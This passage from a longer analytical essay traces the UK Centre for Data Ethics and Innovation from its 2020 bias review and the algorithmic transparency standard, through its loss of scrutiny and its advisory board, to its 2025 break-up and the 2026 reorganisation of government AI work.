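In the same review, the Centre advised Ofcom, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority to find ways to coordinate their work. The three regulators later set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Centre did not claim to have caused this, but its advice is a good example of what the academies meant by stewardship.

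In November 2020 the Centre published its review of bias in algorithmic decision-making, which covered policing, local government, financial services and recruitment. The Centre argued that an organisation remains responsible for its decisions even when an algorithm makes them, and called for more openness about the algorithms public bodies use.

Ministers had promised to answer each review within six months, but it is unclear whether they did. In July 2021, after both deadlines had passed, the Centre described what had followed from each review and did not mention a formal reply to either. It may have left one out, although a reply would have been useful evidence of the Centre's influence.

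### The algorithmic transparency standard

The call for openness had the clearest practical result. In its two-year review, the Centre said it expected more of the public sector because people who dislike how a company uses data can usually go elsewhere, but they cannot easily opt out of essential public services. The Central Digital and Data Office, a team in the Cabinet Office, was developing a standard for disclosing algorithms. The Centre worked with that team and the research firm BritainThinks to ask members of the public what meaningful transparency would look like.

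The government published the first version of what is now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. It is a template in which a public body describes what an algorithmic tool is for, how it works and how it affects decisions. The completed records go into a public repository. According to an account by the team behind the standard for the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, pilots in the first half of 2022 produced the first six records, from central administrations, police forces and regulators.

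Some of the Centre's advisers were then disappointed by the standard's take-up. In September 2023 a member of its advisory board complained in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* that central government had not widely adopted the standard and that ministers had not promoted it in their AI white paper. Marion Oswald, another board member, wrote in the Centre's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) that the standard deserved to be "more widely known and adopted".

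In 2025 the government made records mandatory for central departments and arm's-length bodies. It also promised that departments would publish a record by the end of that year for every relevant tool they had identified as of March. They did so, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site, and public bodies had published 125 records in total by about April 2026.

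That is an achievement for a recommendation from a body with no powers, but it has limits. The 2025 promise did not cover arm's-length bodies, and it depended on departments identifying their own tools. People can also learn from a record that a tool exists, but they get no way to challenge its decisions. The standard became compulsory more than four years after the bias review, in the same year that the government broke up the Centre.

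### The written statement of September 2021

Under the 2018 plan, the Centre's main job was to advise ministers on what data and AI policy should be. On 10 September 2021 John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, told Parliament in a written statement that its primary role would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy". This meant working with organisations on practical projects, testing ways to govern data and removing obstacles to innovation. The Centre was already running pilots in local government, transport, online safety, recruitment and social care.

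Whittingdale also dropped the plan to put the Centre on a statutory footing, writing that its status as an expert committee was "adequate" for its new activities and that the government was not planning legislation "at this time". The Centre would no longer report to Parliament separately from DCMS, which ended the annual report promised in 2018. MPs could scrutinise the Centre in the same way as any other part of the department.

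His main reasons for the new role were that an internal review of the Centre's first two years had shown that organisations needed more active support to innovate responsibly, and that the public consultation on the National Data Strategy had persuaded him to make this the priority. He also expected the work to make British technology and research more competitive. He said the legal changes followed from the new role, because a team that carries out government policy has less need to be a separate legal body than one that judges it.

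The Centre's leaders had already been moving towards practical work, so ministers did not impose it on a reluctant organisation. Roger Taylor, who stepped down as chair in July 2021, wrote in the two-year review that the debate had shifted from choosing ethical principles to applying them, and that the Centre was working "at an increasingly operational level". It had supported the launch of the NHS contact-tracing app and was helping Police Scotland and the Ministry of Defence.

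But practical work was a poor reason to reduce scrutiny, because a team that helps a police force use personal data arguably needs more outside examination than one that writes reports about it. Whittingdale gave no separate reason for ending the reports to Parliament, and the Centre's two-year review had not discussed its legal status.

Some critics of the Centre also opposed a statutory footing. In *Towards the new ICO* (2020), medConfidential, which campaigns on the confidentiality of health records, argued that the government should first rebuild the Centre, with lay members, along the lines of a new data governance panel at the Ministry of Justice. Departments would then hear more than "what a project team is willing to hear". The group said legislation should wait until the rebuilt Centre had proved itself, and might not be necessary even then. It added that if ministers did introduce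 a bill, Parliament would have its first chance to examine the Centre's advice and methods from outside.

The group medConfidential had opposed giving the Centre legal standing until it faced more outside scrutiny. The government gave up on legal standing, but it ignored the group's reasons and removed some of the scrutiny that already existed.

### The end of the advisory board

Whittingdale had announced a new advisory board in the same statement. Under the board's terms of reference (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021), members would advise on projects, help to find partners and raise the Centre's profile. They had no responsibility for the Centre's budget or for approving its publications. If they could not settle a dispute with officials, the Secretary of State could decide what the officials must do.

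The Centre moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023, and its board closed on 9 September that year. According to The Record, the government made no public announcement, although it noted the closure on the board's web page. The government was then preparing to host an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and had given a £100 million budget to a new Frontier AI Taskforce, which focused on the risks of the most advanced models.

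Several people who had worked with the Centre criticised the closure in The Record. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and the board's interim chair, had "strong suspicions" about it and said that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand. A board member who asked for anonymity had expected the board to continue, but learned at short notice, around August, that officials would instead consult individual experts from a pool when a project needed them. The member pointed out that the board had been appointed through the standard public appointments process, which had helped to give the Centre its independence. A former senior official at the Centre blamed a longer decline, saying that by the time the Centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, the government no longer had a clear idea of what it was for.

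The department explained that the board's members had fixed terms and that the Centre's work was changing. It said the Centre would now draw on "a broader group of expertise" from across DSIT. Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister, repeated this to the House of Lords in October and said the terms had ended in September.

Both accounts can be true. The members had two-year terms, so the department was right that their terms had ended. But the board's own rules allowed a one-year extension, and the end of a term does not explain why ministers appointed no successors. In March 2024 another minister, Julia Lopez, ruled out appointing any. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), was that the unit was a directorate of the department and would work with outside experts in other ways. Experts in a pool advise only when asked, so they cannot raise a subject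 that officials would rather avoid, as a standing board can.

In 2021 Whittingdale had called the Centre's status as an expert committee adequate. Under the terms of reference, the board was that committee, so its closure also undid part of his reasoning and left the Centre made up of civil servants.

### A new name, then a break-up

On 6 February 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "data" and "ethics" from the title. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024) explained that the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission" of developing tools that help organisations adopt AI responsibly, in support of DSIT's aim of economic growth. Ian Murray, a minister in the Labour government elected that July, later told Parliament that the remit had not changed with the name, although the functions had evolved since 2018 (Parallel Parliament,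 *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025). The new name described the organisation's work since 2021 better than the old one did.

The unit lasted less than a year. On 22 January 2025 it announced, in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), that DSIT had divided its work and staff among three teams:

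- The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs shared digital services such as GOV.UK, took the work on responsible use of AI and data in the public sector, including algorithmic transparency and technologies that protect privacy.
- A new AI Opportunities Unit took the work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy, together with the Manchester Prize, a government competition for AI projects.
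- The Digital Inclusion team took the research on public attitudes.

The unit said specialists would be more useful close to the people who were introducing AI. That may be right for the transparency standard, which needs officials in each department to fill in records. But separating the public attitudes team from the teams working on AI broke a link the Centre had relied on, since it had used public engagement in all its work.

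In October 2025 Murray answered a series of written questions about the unit. According to two answers on Parallel Parliament, it had 29.9 full-time equivalent staff at the end of the 2022-23 financial year and about 32.9 a year later. The Centre had reported 46 staff in 2021. That number may be a headcount rather than full-time equivalents, but the Centre had probably shrunk considerably before it lost its board or its name.

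Murray's answers about where the work had gone are hard to reconcile. On 20 October, in Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025), he repeated that the public-sector work had moved to GDS. Asked a day later how many people in GDS and elsewhere were doing equivalent work, he said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of GDS. He said DSIT had integrated the unit's functions into "other DSIT policy teams" after the unit was "disbanded as a distinct directorate".

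The earlier answer is better supported. It matches the unit's own announcement, and GDS's *Guidance for AI adoption* shows that GDS had a Responsible Data and AI Team by 2026. Murray may have meant only that GDS had merged the work with its own and could no longer count the staff separately. Either way, he gave no current staff numbers, so Parliament could not tell whether the government was putting more or less effort into the work than before.

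### The Responsible AI Advisory Panel

When the unit announced the break-up, it also promised that the Government Digital Service (GDS) would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. GDS invited applications in July 2025 (*DSIT seeks AI experts for new Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, 2025). The panel first met on 2 March 2026, more than a year after the promise and two and a half years after the old board closed.

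Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign organisation Connected by Data and used to lead the Open Data Institute, chairs the panel. The 14 members listed in Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* include Neil Lawrence, Justine Roberts, who founded the parenting website Mumsnet, and representatives of the Trades Union Congress, Lloyds Banking Group and the Local Government Association. The membership is broader than a panel made up mostly of technical experts and lawyers, and it goes some way towards what medConfidential had wanted.

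So far the panel has published short summaries of two meetings and a blog post. Members used the first meeting to discuss which questions to routinely ask teams building AI systems, according to Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary minutes* (2026). At the second, in June, they reviewed Gov Voice, a project to use voice AI in government call centres, and spent much of the meeting on how to tell the public about AI tools, including the role of the transparency standard. Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026) shows that they wanted projects to measure public trust as well as efficiency.

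In the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), Tennison called the panel a pilot and wrote that it "is not a governance body" and cannot give assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly. The panel plans an independent report at the end of its initial term. The panel deals with the government's own use of AI, so the taxi service that Onwurah described to MPs would fall outside its work.

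### Who looks at the whole now

In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and split up the Centre's former work again. GDS went to DCMS, where the Centre had begun, while the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and public sector AI adoption, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The September 2026 structure chart from DCMS (2026) still places the Government Chief AI Officer within GDS. The panel therefore advises a service in DCMS on a subject that is now the Cabinet Office's responsibility.

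The reorganisation was still incomplete in September. Ministers admitted that they had not yet allocated a "small number of policy areas" (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026). Civil Service World's comment article *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warned that putting AI policy and data policy in different departments could make it harder to make good decisions. Some of the Centre's work has continued through these changes. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026).

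No public body appears to have the job of reviewing data governance as a whole. The Information Commission, which has replaced the ICO, covers data protection and freedom of information. A new AI Taskforce in the Cabinet Office drives the government's own AI strategy. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum comes closest, but it helps regulators work together and has no remit to monitor areas that none of them covers.

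Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found a similar gap in its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. After hearing from regulators, companies and campaigners, the committee concluded that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", so some people who suffer harm cannot get redress. The committee looked at AI rather than all data governance, but much of the data use that worried the academies now involves AI. It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The Centre had advised against a single AI regulator in 2021, arguing that AI poses different problems in each sector and that existing regulators should learn to handle them.
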